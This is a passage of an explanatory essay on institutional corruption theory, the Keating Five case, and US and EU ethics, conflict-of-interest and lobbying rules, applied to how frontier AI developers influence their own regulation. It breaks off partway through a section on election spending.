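# Institutional corruption and AI developers: whether conflict-of-interest rules are enough

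## What is institutional corruption, and how does it differ from bribery?

Institutional corruption is influence, usually lawful, that draws an institution away from its purpose or subverts its legitimate procedures. It doesn't require a bribe, and the people involved may reasonably believe they are just doing their jobs. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the idea its modern form in the early 1990s. *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (Thompson, 2018), a survey of the field, found that scholars had since applied it to drug companies, the mass media, universities, hospitals, think tanks and banks. Companies that build advanced AI are a newer candidate. They lobby on the laws that would govern them, write many of the safety rules they follow, and help check their own compliance. We need to know what the idea covers before we can judge whether it fits these companies and whether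 the conflict-of-interest rules that governments wrote for public officials could deal with the problem.

### The Keating Five

Thompson's model case is a banking scandal. Charles Keating ran American Continental, a property company that bought Lincoln Savings and Loan of Irvine, California, in 1984. Lincoln took federally insured deposits and put much of the money into land, building projects and high-yield bonds. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated such lenders, limited their direct investments to a tenth of their assets. By the end of 1986, the board had found that Lincoln was about $600 million over the limit and had $135 million in unreported losses.

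Keating gave about $1.3 million to the campaigns and causes of five US senators and asked them for help. On 9 April 1987 all five met the examiners handling the Lincoln case. Dennis DeConcini of Arizona began by telling them that what they were considering could "injure a constituent". In May the examiners recommended that the government seize Lincoln, but the board's new chairman, M. Danny Wall, did not act. Lincoln stayed open for nearly two more years, and in that time its staff sold customers uninsured bonds in the parent company. About 23,000 people held those bonds when they became worthless. A chronology in the Los Angeles Times (1991) put the eventual cost to taxpayers at $2.6 billion; other estimates are as high as $3.4 billion.

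Nothing the senators did was plainly illegal. American campaigns depend on private contributions, and voters expect senators to help them with federal agencies. John McCain, one of the five, compared his role to helping "the little lady who didn't get her Social Security". Bribery law did not fit well because it requires proof of a specific exchange. The legal commentator Taylor pointed out in *Thrift Thuggery* that a legislator can nearly always explain a favour for a contributor as constituent service, even when five senators from four states claim the same constituent.

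The Senate Ethics Committee investigated for 15 months and judged Alan Cranston of California most harshly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ethics Panel Says Cranston Broke Rules in Keating Ties* (1991), Cranston had solicited $994,000 from Keating, of which $850,000 went to voter-registration groups and only $49,000 to his own Senate and presidential campaigns. In September 1987, after Wall had postponed a field visit to Lincoln, Cranston's fundraiser told him about the delay in a memo and added, "You should ask Keating for $250,000." Keating's lobbyist delivered the cheques that November, at a meeting where Cranston agreed to contact a regulator for Keating. The lobbyist later testified under a grant of immunity that there had been no bargain, and the committee did not find one.

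The committee's resolution, in the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts* (1991), records that Cranston broke no law and no specific Senate rule, had no corrupt intent and received no personal financial benefit. It still reprimands him as severely as the committee's powers allowed, because "fund-raising and official activities were substantially linked". Cranston accepted the reprimand but told the Senate that there was no established norm for him to have violated. He asked whether a senator could help only people who hadn't contributed, or only people who hadn't contributed lately. Senator Warren Rudman, a member of the committee, called this "poppycock" and said that the link rested on money, timing and other circumstances that were missing from the other four cases. But the committee had already conceded that no written standard covered senators who intervene for their contributors, so Cranston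 was right about the rules. If something had gone wrong, neither bribery law nor the Senate's written code covered it.

### Gain, access and tendency

Thompson contrasts institutional corruption with individual corruption, in which an official trades a public act for personal gain. The two differ by degree in what the official gets, what the other side gets, and what connects those benefits.

A bribe benefits an official personally, and the official does not need it to do the job. Politicians do need campaign money, endorsements and publicity, and a democracy needs them to seek these things because it relies on their wanting to be re-elected. Thompson calls such benefits institutional gain. Seeking institutional gain can be just as self-interested as taking a bribe, but it serves a function that even an honest institution needs, which makes reform harder. A legislature can ban bribes without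 losing anything it needs, but if it bans a source of institutional gain, it has to find the money or support elsewhere. Thompson argues that the same holds outside politics: drug research needs funding, though not necessarily directly from drug companies, and an auditor needs fees, though it should not depend entirely on fees from one company whose books it audits.

Someone who pays a bribe usually wants a specific act, such as a contract or a tax break. In institutional corruption the contributor more often gets access, meaning a better chance to exert influence than most citizens have. Thompson's 1995 book, quoted in City Ethics' *Ethics in Congress I*, described a "procedurally improper" service. The 2018 version of the theory replaces this with access, which may be perfectly fair in itself; whether it is corrupt depends on how it is tied to the gain. This change follows the evidence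 from studies, which have generally failed to find a significant correlation between contributions and legislators' votes but have found that large contributors get more access. Some contributors give to both sides of the same issue, which makes more sense as a way to get a hearing than as a way to buy a vote. Keating got both access and action. Cranston arranged for him to meet Wall on 28 January 1988, and on 10 February Cranston received cheques for $500,000.

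In a bribery case, a motive connects the gain and the favour, and a prosecutor has to show that the official knew, or should have known, that one came in exchange for the other. Institutional corruption requires only that the official took the gain and gave the advantage under conditions that tend to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures. In *Institutional Corruptions*, the law professor Lessig (2013) compares ordinary corruption to a bullet fired into someone's heart and the institutional kind to a bullet fired into the trees, which may hit someone, though nobody can tell from the shot alone. Because institutional corruption does not require a corrupt motive, Cranston's good intentions, which the committee accepted, were no defence.

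Saying that a procedure has been subverted requires an account of how it should work. Thompson's early work offered three principles for legislators: decide on the merits, play by the rules, and keep the public's confidence. Rudman's standard, that a senator must decide whether to intervene without regard to contributions, is close to the first.

The tendency test also explains why conflict-of-interest rules are based on circumstances, such as owning shares in a company one regulates, and apply regardless of the official's state of mind. Thompson compares the rules to abstinence, since they require officials to avoid situations that have led to corruption before, rather than entering them and taking care.

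Real cases are often mixtures. McCain had taken flights on Keating's plane while he was a member of the House and did not repay the cost until years later. A free flight is personal gain; a campaign contribution is not; and the same man received both from the same source. (The committee said it had no jurisdiction over the flights.)

Thompson also thinks institutional corruption is usually more harmful than individual corruption. *Two Concepts of Corruption* argues that in advanced societies, individual corruption typically consists of isolated acts with limited effects, while institutional corruption is built into an organisation's routines and carried on by respectable people. That seems right for the US Senate, but it is less obviously right in general, since bribery can be routine too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Indian police stations that work as little more than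 extortion agencies, and it counts bribery on that scale as institutional corruption. Some theorists doubt that there can be corruption at all without a culpable individual, and this dispute matters a good deal when the accused is a company.

### Lessig's definition

Lawrence Lessig, who directed a research centre on ethics at Harvard, wanted a definition of institutional corruption that would work for any institution with a purpose. He starts with the analogy of a compass, whose needle points to magnetic north until someone brings a magnet close and deflects it, even though nothing in the compass is broken.

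Lawrence Lessig's 2013 definition, which Thompson quotes, describes "a systemic and strategic influence which is legal, or even currently ethical" and which makes an institution less effective, either by diverting it from its purpose or by weakening its ability to achieve that purpose. Where trust matters to the purpose, the harm includes a loss of public trust or of the institution's trustworthiness.

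In Lessig's definition, "systemic" means regular and predictable, so a one-off lapse does not count. "Strategic" means that somebody uses the influence to produce the deviation, which rules out mere inefficiency, such as a lazy agency's poor performance. Money is the most common influence, though Lessig allows others, such as ideology among judges. The words about legality exclude bribery and theft, which already have names, and "currently" leaves room for the rules to change once people recognise the problem. Thompson doubts that legality is a necessary condition, and takes the point to be that institutional corruption need not involve anything illegal.

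Under the definition's effectiveness clause, an influence corrupts an institution only if it makes the institution less effective. The institution must also have a purpose, though its deviation from that purpose can be partial. Ideological judges, for example, might decide most cases as other judges would and deviate only where ideology is at stake. Lessig also distinguishes whether the public trusts an institution from whether it has reason to. A public health agency whose advice people ignore has failed at its job even if the advice is sound, and an agency can keep the public's trust after it has stopped deserving it.

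Thompson would put less weight on an institution's purpose. People disagree about what government is for and settle the question through political procedures, so he treats damage to those procedures as more basic, and loss of effectiveness or trust as its usual result. The difference matters in AI policy, where people disagree sharply about whether a regulator should mainly prevent catastrophes, protect consumers or keep an industry competitive. Applying Lessig's definition requires settling that disagreement first, while Thompson's can be used without settling it, by asking whether the companies got their way through a fair process.

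Lessig argues that this definition of corruption has two implications. First, it is morally neutral. It applies to the Mafia as well as to the Church, so an influence that made the Mafia worse at its business would count as corrupting it. Second, calling an influence corrupting does not settle whether anyone should stop it. The influence may do more good than harm, or the drawbacks of reform may outweigh its benefits. Lessig's example is the *Washington Post*, which corrupted the Nixon presidency under this definition because its reporting made the administration less effective and less trusted. Hardly anyone thinks the *Post* should have stopped. Lessig seems to have reached this position over time, since the March 2013 working paper still defined institutional corruption as an influence that "illegitimately" weakens an institution, and the later definition drops the word.

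A neutral definition of institutional corruption can mislead, because most people hear "corruption" as an accusation. A critic who shows that AI companies' lobbying fits the definition has shown that it draws an institution away from its purpose, but must still argue that the effect is bad enough to justify a remedy.

### Dependence corruption

Lessig's best-known application of the idea, dependence corruption, is narrower. It occurs when an institution comes to depend on someone other than those it is meant to depend on. To explain it, Lessig invents a country called Lesterland, which is just like the United States except that it holds two elections. Only people named Lester, about 0.05% of the population, vote in the first. Everyone votes in the second, but only candidates who did extremely well among the Lesters can run. The voters have the final say, but every politician has a strong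 reason to please the Lesters and an equally strong reason to leave the two-election system alone.

Lessig claims that American congressional elections already work this way, with campaign funders in place of the Lesters. In 2010 only 0.26% of Americans gave more than $200 to any congressional campaign, and about 0.05% gave the maximum. Members of Congress spend between 30% and 70% of their time raising money, according to figures from his 2014 lectures in the University of Chicago Magazine's *Under the influence*. The *Federalist Papers*, the essays that argued for ratifying the US Constitution, describe a branch of Congress "dependent upon the People alone", and Lessig stresses the word "alone". For him, being independent means depending on the right thing, as an independent judge depends on the law. A Congress that also depends on a small group of funders, whose interests differ from the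 people's, has a second dependence that nobody intended.

This gives a quicker test than Thompson's. Suppose one legislator votes to please a large union whose members reliably turn out to vote, and another votes to please a business association that reliably gives money to its allies. Thompson's principle about merits seems to rule out both or neither. Lessig can distinguish them because the union offers votes, which every adult citizen has, while the association offers money on a scale that most citizens could never match. Lessig also assigns individual blame differently. In his view, members of Congress do nothing wrong by raising money, but they do wrong by not working to change the system that makes it necessary.

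Thompson grants that dependence is easy to see and points directly to a remedy, which is to remove the problematic contributions or broaden their sources, but he objects that it misses too much. A politician may socialise with lobbyists who have never given a dollar, depend on them for nothing, and still give them a hearing that other people can't get. Lessig concedes that dependence corruption covers only some institutional corruption. It also covers some individual corruption, such as an addict selling votes for drugs.

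### How capture differs

Regulatory capture is the more familiar charge against an industry that shapes its own regulation. In the standard definition, policy moves away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom, 2013) gives this definition before asking for more rigour. The definition depends only on where policy ends up, and the Tobin Project, a research organisation, describes several ways it can get there: outright purchase, which is illegal and probably rare in the United States; unspoken deals over campaign money or future jobs; and a shared culture in which no deal is necessary. The Tobin Project also treats capture as a matter of degree. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a centralised AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, accepts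 that the process "need not be a corrupt one".

Institutional corruption is one way an agency can be captured, but either can occur without the other. A company could capture an agency by ordinary bribery. Conversely, the Ethics Committee reprimanded Cranston without asking whether the Bank Board had given in to the pressure, and Rudman told the Senate that it was irrelevant whether the intervention had worked.

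Capture and institutional corruption also require different evidence. To establish capture, one has to show that policy actually changed and that the change went against the public interest. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and journalists have been far too casual about this. They write that a bitter quarrel between a father and son just before the father's murder makes the son a suspect but wouldn't convict him. Their historical example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, assured a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come round to the "railroad view of things". Writers have cited the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it proves only that one interested observer expected this to happen. Institutional corruption in Thompson's sense is easier to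 show, since a tendency is enough, but a finding of it tells us less about what happened to policy. Lessig's version falls between the two because it requires some real loss of effectiveness or trust.

### The institutions at stake in AI

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Institutional corruption could affect four kinds of institution: legislatures that write AI law, regulators that apply it, outside assessors that test models or audit developers' safety practices, and developers that say they have a public mission.

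Legislatures and regulators need to understand a technology that changes quickly and that AI companies know best. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as the conditions that make capture more likely, and counts AI tools among the prime examples of all three. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and those people have a stake in the outcome. Expertise is an institutional gain in Thompson's terms, because a regulator needs it to do its work. Telling officials to stop talking to developers would therefore help only if they could get the knowledge elsewhere. Outside assessors similarly need access to the models and to the people who built them, and the developer controls much of that access. Even an assessor that refuses every gift may therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the company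 it assesses.

Lessig's definition is hardest to apply to the developers. If a company's purpose is to make money for its shareholders, commercial pressure can't divert it from that purpose. OpenAI, though, says that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and on Lessig's definition commercial influence could corrupt an institution with a purpose like that. But the company can also revise its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem with Lessig's neutrality about what an institution's purpose should be, using the example of a university. It objects that if education is merely the purpose a university happens to have, the university would be entitled to put profit first, as a shop may.

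## What do bribery, gift and conflict-of-interest rules forbid, and whom do they bind?

US federal rules against improper influence on officials differ in how much someone has to prove. A bribery case requires proof of a corrupt exchange, while gift and conflict-of-interest rules can require only proof that an official accepted a dinner or owned shares. Nearly all these rules bind people with a public duty, and they apply to a company that wants something from the government mainly as a giver.

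### Bribes and gratuities

Section 201 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, creates the offences of bribery and illegal gratuity. Bribery is corruptly giving or offering an official anything of value to influence an official act, or corruptly seeking or taking it in return for being influenced. It carries up to 15 years in prison, and a court can also bar the offender from federal office. An illegal gratuity is a payment "for or because of" an official act. It requires no corrupt bargain and carries up to two years.

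Both offences cover members of Congress, executive officials and anyone else acting for the United States in an official function. An outside assessor that tests AI models on behalf of a federal agency might therefore count as a public official, but one that runs the same tests for the developer would not.

The giver commits a crime too, and the giver can be an organisation. In the 1990s prosecutors charged Sun-Diamond Growers, a farm trade association, with giving the Secretary of Agriculture about $5,900 worth of tennis tickets, luggage, meals and other presents. The Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that a gift is illegal under the federal gratuity statute only if it is tied to a specific official act, so the statute doesn't cover presents given just to keep a regulator friendly.

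The Court later narrowed the meaning of "official act" as well. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016, opinion published by Justia), it unanimously threw out a jury's conviction of Robert McDonnell, the governor of Virginia. McDonnell and his wife had taken $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from Jonnie Williams, whose company made a supplement from a compound found in tobacco. Williams wanted Virginia's public universities to study it. He bought the governor a Rolex and lent him a Ferrari. McDonnell arranged meetings for Williams, hosted events and contacted other officials.

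The Court held that an official act is a decision or action on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power. Starting a university study would qualify, and so would pressing another official to start one. Agreeing to perform an official act is enough, even if the official never does it. But setting up a meeting, hosting an event or calling a colleague to talk about the study is not an official act by itself. The justices worried that a broader reading would make officials afraid to help constituents, which is close to what Cranston told the Senate. After *McDonnell*, an official who trades only access has generally not taken a federal bribe. Thompson thinks access is what contributors usually get.

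State and local officials come under a different statute, section 666, which the Supreme Court restricted to bribes in *Snyder v. United States* (2024). James Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, when the city bought five rubbish trucks from a local dealer for about $1.1 million. The next year the dealer paid him $13,000, which Snyder said was for consulting. The Court held, by six votes to three, that section 666 does not forbid a reward for a past act unless the official agreed to it beforehand. Federal officials remain subject to the gratuity offence in section 201. State and local rules govern gratuities to the roughly 19 million other officials, and these rules vary widely. Within Indiana alone, the Court found local gift limits of $50, $100, $200 and $300. This affects AI policy because states, including California and New York, have passed their own AI safety laws.

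### Gifts

Executive-branch employees must also follow standards of conduct that apply even when there is no exchange. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) writes the standards, and each agency applies them to its own staff. The most recent general revision is OGE's *Modernization Updates to Standards of Ethical Conduct* (2024). Employees may not accept a gift offered because of their position, or any gift from a "prohibited source". That term covers anyone who does business with the agency, seeks action from it, is regulated by it, or has interests that the employee's work could substantially affect.

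The best-known exception is for small gifts. The eCFR's *Exceptions to the prohibition for acceptance of certain gifts*, the government's online text as of August 2026, allows unsolicited gifts worth up to $20 per occasion and $50 a year from one source. Cash and shares do not qualify at any value. A company and its employees count as one source, so if four people at a contractor each give a $10 present, they use up $40 of the yearly allowance. A recipient offered a $60 pair of theatre tickets cannot accept them by paying the $40 excess, and must pay the full price or decline them.

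The $20 limit dates from 1992. OGE kept it in a 2016 revision, though FEDweek, a newsletter for federal staff, quoted the agency as admitting that "$20 may not buy the sort of lunch that it bought in 1992". As of August 2026, the current rulemaking listed in OGE's *Public Participation Opportunities* included no proposal to change the limit.

Accepting a gift may be unwise even when the rules permit it. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a vendor gives a presentation to a Peace Corps employee who buys office supplies, then offers to buy her a lunch that costs less than $20. The rules allow her to accept, but she declines because the timing suggests that the vendor wants to influence a purchase.

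Under a separate exception for larger events, an employee with written approval may attend a "widely attended gathering" free of charge if a large number of people with a range of views will be there and the agency has an interest in the employee going. If someone other than the sponsor chooses the guest and pays, the organisers must expect more than 100 people, and the value of the free place is capped. The cap was $480 in August 2026, and the Office of Government Ethics announced in November that it had gone up. In the regulation's example, a utility executive invites an Energy Department official to a small dinner with a few colleagues and one consumer advocate. The official must refuse, and would also have to refuse a banquet for forty of the company's officials, because those present would not have diverse views.

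These limits keep a lobbyist from buying an official's goodwill with gifts, but they do not restrict how much time the official may spend listening to the lobbyist.

### Shares, jobs and other financial interests

Section 208 of Title 18, the main conflict-of-interest statute, forbids executive-branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that would affect their own financial interests. It also covers the interests of certain others, including a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer, and a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job. Prosecutors must show that the employee knew of the interest, but not that it changed the decision. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was wilful.

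The statute's reach depends largely on the phrase "particular matter", which covers a contract or investigation involving one company and also a decision focused on an identifiable group, such as an industry. A safety rule for frontier developers would therefore count, while a broad policy for the whole economy would not. This boundary can be contentious. In January 2026 the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center (2026) asked the Justice Department's inspector general to investigate whether Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, had broken section 208 by issuing a prosecution policy that benefited the digital-asset industry. This is an allegation, not a finding, but it shows how the statute might apply to an industry-wide policy.

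An official with a conflict has three main ways to deal with it:

- **Recusal** means withdrawing from the decision. The official keeps the shares, and a colleague does the work.
- **Divestiture** means selling the asset. OGE can issue a certificate that lets the official postpone capital gains tax on the sale, so that taking a public job does not trigger a large tax bill.
- **A waiver** is written permission to take part despite the conflict. The person who appointed the official must find that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. In July 2024 the Office of Government Ethics announced that it would list the people who receive these waivers.

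OGE's regulations also exempt small holdings in publicly traded companies. An employee who owns up to $15,000 of a company's shares may work on a matter in which that company is a party. For an industry-wide rule, the limit is $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 across all of them. Diversified mutual funds are exempt at any value. The exemption for shares does not cover privately held companies, so even a small stake in a private AI developer can disqualify an employee from decisions that affect the company.

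A separate impartiality rule covers ties that are not financial. For a year after leaving a developer, a new official should normally stay out of matters in which that developer is a party, unless the agency gives permission. But the rule applies mainly to contracts, investigations and other matters with named parties, so someone who left a developer last month and sold all their shares in it could usually help write a regulation for the whole AI industry.

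Agencies find most conflicts by reading officials' financial disclosure reports. Senior officials file public reports, and many others file confidential ones. In July 2026 OGE exempted certain career employees from ethics reporting. Prosecutions are rare. In TRAC's federal enforcement records, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* shows two prosecutions under section 208 in fiscal 2026, and *Bribery of public officials and witnesses* shows 48 under section 201 by March of that year. Low numbers could mean that officials comply or that nobody is looking for violations. Campaign Legal Center's *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs* (Dylus-Yukins and Payne, 2026) leans towards the second explanation for 2025, describing lower compliance across the executive branch and a persistent failure to report and prosecute violations.

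### Leaving government

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and its industry, in both directions. The rules apply to departing officials before they resign. The gift regulation gives the example of a Federal Communications Commission employee who drafts rules for cable companies and wants a job at one. The employee must stop work on the rules before discussing the job. After that, the company may pay for the flight, hotel and meals for an interview.

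Section 207 of Title 18 permanently bars former employees from contacting the government on someone else's behalf about a matter involving specific parties, such as a contract, if they worked on it personally and substantially. The bar lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year of service. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency on any matter for one year after leaving, and the most senior face a broader two-year ban.

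Under these rules, a former regulator can still join a developer the day after leaving office and advise its lobbyists behind the scenes, provided they make no forbidden contact and keep confidential information secret. The longest bans usually don't apply to regulations, because a general rule has no specific parties. An official who drafted an AI testing rule could therefore lobby on it after any cooling-off period ended.

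Several presidents have filled some of these gaps by having their appointees sign ethics pledges, which included longer cooling-off periods and a ban on gifts from lobbyists. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's pledge in January 2025. The Office of Government Ethics' *Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire* for that year dropped its section on pledges.

### Congress, part-time officials and advisory committees

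Members of Congress are subject to the bribery statute but not to section 208. A senator may own shares in a company and vote on a bill that affects it. Senate rules forbid members to use their position to advance legislation whose principal purpose is to benefit only themselves, their family or a limited class to which they belong, but few bills are that narrow. House members by custom decide for themselves whether a personal interest should keep them from voting. The STOCK Act of 2012 requires members to disclose share trades above $1,000 within 45 days.

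Congress is stricter about gifts. Its members and staff may accept gifts worth less than $50 each, as long as those from any one source total less than $100 a year, but not from registered lobbyists or companies that employ them. Exceptions include receptions and large events. Campaign contributions do not count as gifts, so the rules would not have covered most of what Keating gave the five senators. Senators may not lobby Congress for two years after leaving office, and House members may not do so for one year.

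The executive branch has looser rules for part-time experts. In 1962 Congress created the category of "special government employee", someone an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. The attorney general explained in a 1963 memorandum that the old rules had kept experts away, and that the new law imposed "a lesser array of prohibitions" to attract people whose main jobs were outside government. These employees may generally keep their outside jobs and salaries. Section 208 still applies to them, but an agency can grant a waiver to a member of an advisory committee if it certifies that its need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. OGE also lets committee members advise on industry-wide matters that affect their employers, as long as the employer is affected no differently from the rest of the industry. This exemption covers conflicts that arise from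 the member's job, but not those that arise from owning shares in the employer.

Gift rules also make exceptions for them. In one of the eCFR's examples, a member of an Army environmental committee also runs a consulting business. The member may accept a $50 dinner from a client that does construction for the Army, unless the purpose of the dinner is to discuss the committee's work.

Some committee members are not government employees. Agencies can appoint "representatives" to speak for an outside group, such as an industry or a union, and the conflict-of-interest statutes do not apply to them because they are expected to favor that group. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 tries to control this bias in the committee as a whole. It requires a fair balance of viewpoints, generally open meetings, public records, and safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests. The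 act covers groups that give an agency collective advice, so it does not apply to a company that gives its own advice in a private meeting.

### What lobbyists must disclose

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and US law mostly requires lobbyists to report what they do rather than forbidding it. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. These thresholds are adjusted for inflation every four years, most recently in January 2025. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client or employer on lobbying.

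Quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act list the issues and bills lobbied on, the agencies or houses of Congress contacted, the lobbyists' names and the approximate amount spent. Twice a year, lobbyists also report certain political contributions and certify that they have not knowingly broken Congress's gift rules. Knowingly violating the act can bring a civil penalty of up to $200,000, and doing so corruptly can bring up to five years in prison. But the reports do not have to show which officials a lobbyist met or what wording the lobbyist asked for. In the executive branch, the act covers mainly political appointees and other senior officials, so contacts with most career staff do not count.

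### The European Union

The EU's Staff Regulations forbid its civil servants, including those in the European Commission's AI Office, to handle a matter in which a personal interest could impair their independence. An official with such an interest must tell the institution, which can give the matter to someone else. Officials need permission to accept gifts, but Commission guidance from 2012 presumes permission for gifts worth up to €50. For two years after leaving, former officials must tell their institution about new jobs. The institution can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests and relates to the official's last three years of work, a power that section 207 does not give US agencies. For a year after leaving, former senior officials may not, in principle, lobby their former colleagues on subjects they used to handle.

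The EU's Transparency Register covers lobbyists, and the Parliament, the Council and the Commission run it under a 2021 agreement. Registration is formally voluntary, but senior Commission officials will not meet an organisation that isn't registered. Registered organisations publish their clients or funders, the EU laws they try to influence and an estimate of their annual spending. The main sanction is removal from the register, after which an organisation loses its access. American law, by contrast, punishes lobbyists who fail to register but lets officials meet them anyway.

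### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is bound | What triggers it | Remedy or penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery, section 201(b) | Federal officials, members of Congress, and givers | A corrupt exchange for influence over an official act | Up to 15 years in prison | Justice Department |
| Gratuities, section 201(c) | The same people, and former officials | A payment for a specific official act | Up to 2 years in prison | Justice Department |
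| Executive-branch gift rules | Executive-branch employees | A gift from a prohibited source, or because of official position | Refuse, return or pay for it; workplace discipline | Employing agency, under OGE's rules |
| Financial conflicts, section 208 | Executive-branch employees; more waivers and exemptions for part-time experts | Shares, an outside job or a job negotiation | Recusal, divestiture or waiver; criminal and civil penalties | Agencies and Justice Department |
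| Post-employment, section 207 | Former officials, including members of Congress | Past work on a matter, or a senior post | Temporary or permanent ban on certain contacts | Justice Department |
| House and Senate rules | Members and staff | Gifts; very narrow financial interests | Refusal, disclosure, reprimand | Ethics committees |
| Federal Advisory Committee Act | Agencies that use committees | Collective advice from outsiders | Balanced membership, open meetings | General Services Administration and courts |
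| Lobbying Disclosure Act | Lobbyists and the organisations that employ them | Paid lobbying above a threshold | Registration and reports; civil and criminal penalties | Congressional officers and Justice Department |
| EU Staff Regulations | EU civil servants | A personal interest, a gift or a new job | Reassignment, refusal, or a ban on the job | Employing institution |
| EU Transparency Register | Organisations that lobby the EU | Seeking meetings and other access | Registration; removal for breaches | Joint secretariat of the three institutions |

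Most of these rules address a person who has a public duty and also a secondary interest, such as shares, a gift or a possible job, that could bias how he or she performs that duty. The rules either remove the interest or take the person off the decision. This works best when the official can sell or refuse the interest, and when a colleague without the same interest can take over.

A company has no public duty of this kind. Bribery law restricts what it may give, and lobbying law requires it to file reports. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to withdraw from discussions of a regulation because the regulation would affect its profits.

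### An example: shares and a dinner

Suppose an official at the US Commerce Department is helping to draft testing rules for frontier AI models. The official owns $30,000 of shares in a publicly traded developer. A lobbyist for that developer offers to buy the official a $45 dinner to talk about the draft.

If the lobbyist offers the dinner in exchange for a change to the draft, it is a bribe, however small. If it rewards a change already made, it may be an illegal gratuity. A dinner with no link to a specific act is neither a bribe nor an illegal gratuity.

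The gift rules still apply, because the developer has interests that the official's work could affect. The dinner costs more than $20, so the official must decline it or pay the full $45. An $18 lunch would be within the limit, but the official would have good reason to refuse it too while the draft was open.

Paying for dinner does not resolve the conflict created by the official's $30,000 of shares in the developer. The testing rule would affect an identifiable industry, and the limit for such matters is $25,000 in one company. The official must stop working on the rule, sell at least $5,000 of the shares or get a waiver. If the matter were an investigation of that developer alone, the limit would be $15,000, and a sale would have to cover at least half the shares.

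The rules allow the dinner once the official has sold enough shares and paid for the meal. The lobbyist may spend the whole evening explaining which tests the developer wants left out of the rule, and the official may find the explanation useful and act on it. If the official is a career specialist, the developer does not have to count the dinner as a lobbying contact.

The result depends on who the guest is. A member of Congress could keep all $30,000 of the shares and vote on an AI bill, but could not let the lobbyist pay for an ordinary meal, whatever its price. The lobbyist could, however, attend the member's fundraising dinner and give up to $3,500 per election to the campaign. If the guest were the developer's own employee, serving as an industry representative on an advisory committee, these rules would restrict neither the shares nor the dinner.

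## How do AI developers influence the laws written for them?

AI developers influence legislation mainly through lobbying, election spending, agenda-setting, research funding and the supply of technical information. Gift and conflict-of-interest rules cover almost none of this. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early study of these channels. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means influence over the problems and remedies that officials consider. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named the management of information. These counts reflect which channels the experts had noticed and don't measure how well each one works. The interviews took place before AI companies and their investors began spending large sums on elections.

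### Lobbying

A developer that lobbies pays people to give officials explanations, proposed wording and warnings about what a bill might do. This gets the developer a hearing while the text can still change.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

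Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown especially fast. It rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the same quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, more than Nvidia (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026).

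These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, and companies don't have to break them down by issue, so we can't tell how much of Meta's $5.9 million went to lobbying on AI safety rules. In the second quarter, OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, while Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety and energy as well as AI transparency, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

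Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, but many of them worked for hospitals, banks, media companies and manufacturers. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted only lobbyists for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. It found 307 in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than one for every two members of Congress.

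The largest AI companies have mainly asked the federal government for a single national standard to replace separate state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a tax bill to suspend enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but Congress dropped the provision at the last minute. That December, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state laws that conflict with his administration's policy. Bloomberg Government pointed out that a lasting national standard would still need an act of Congress.

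Henshall (2024) reported in TIME that many AI companies spoke publicly of cooperating with regulation but tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings. Lobbying reports can't show whether this is still true, because they don't record what anyone asked for.

### Election spending

Most of the AI money in the 2026 midterm elections went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. A super PAC buys advertisements for or against candidates rather than giving them money, so a politician gets either help or the threat of well-funded opposition.

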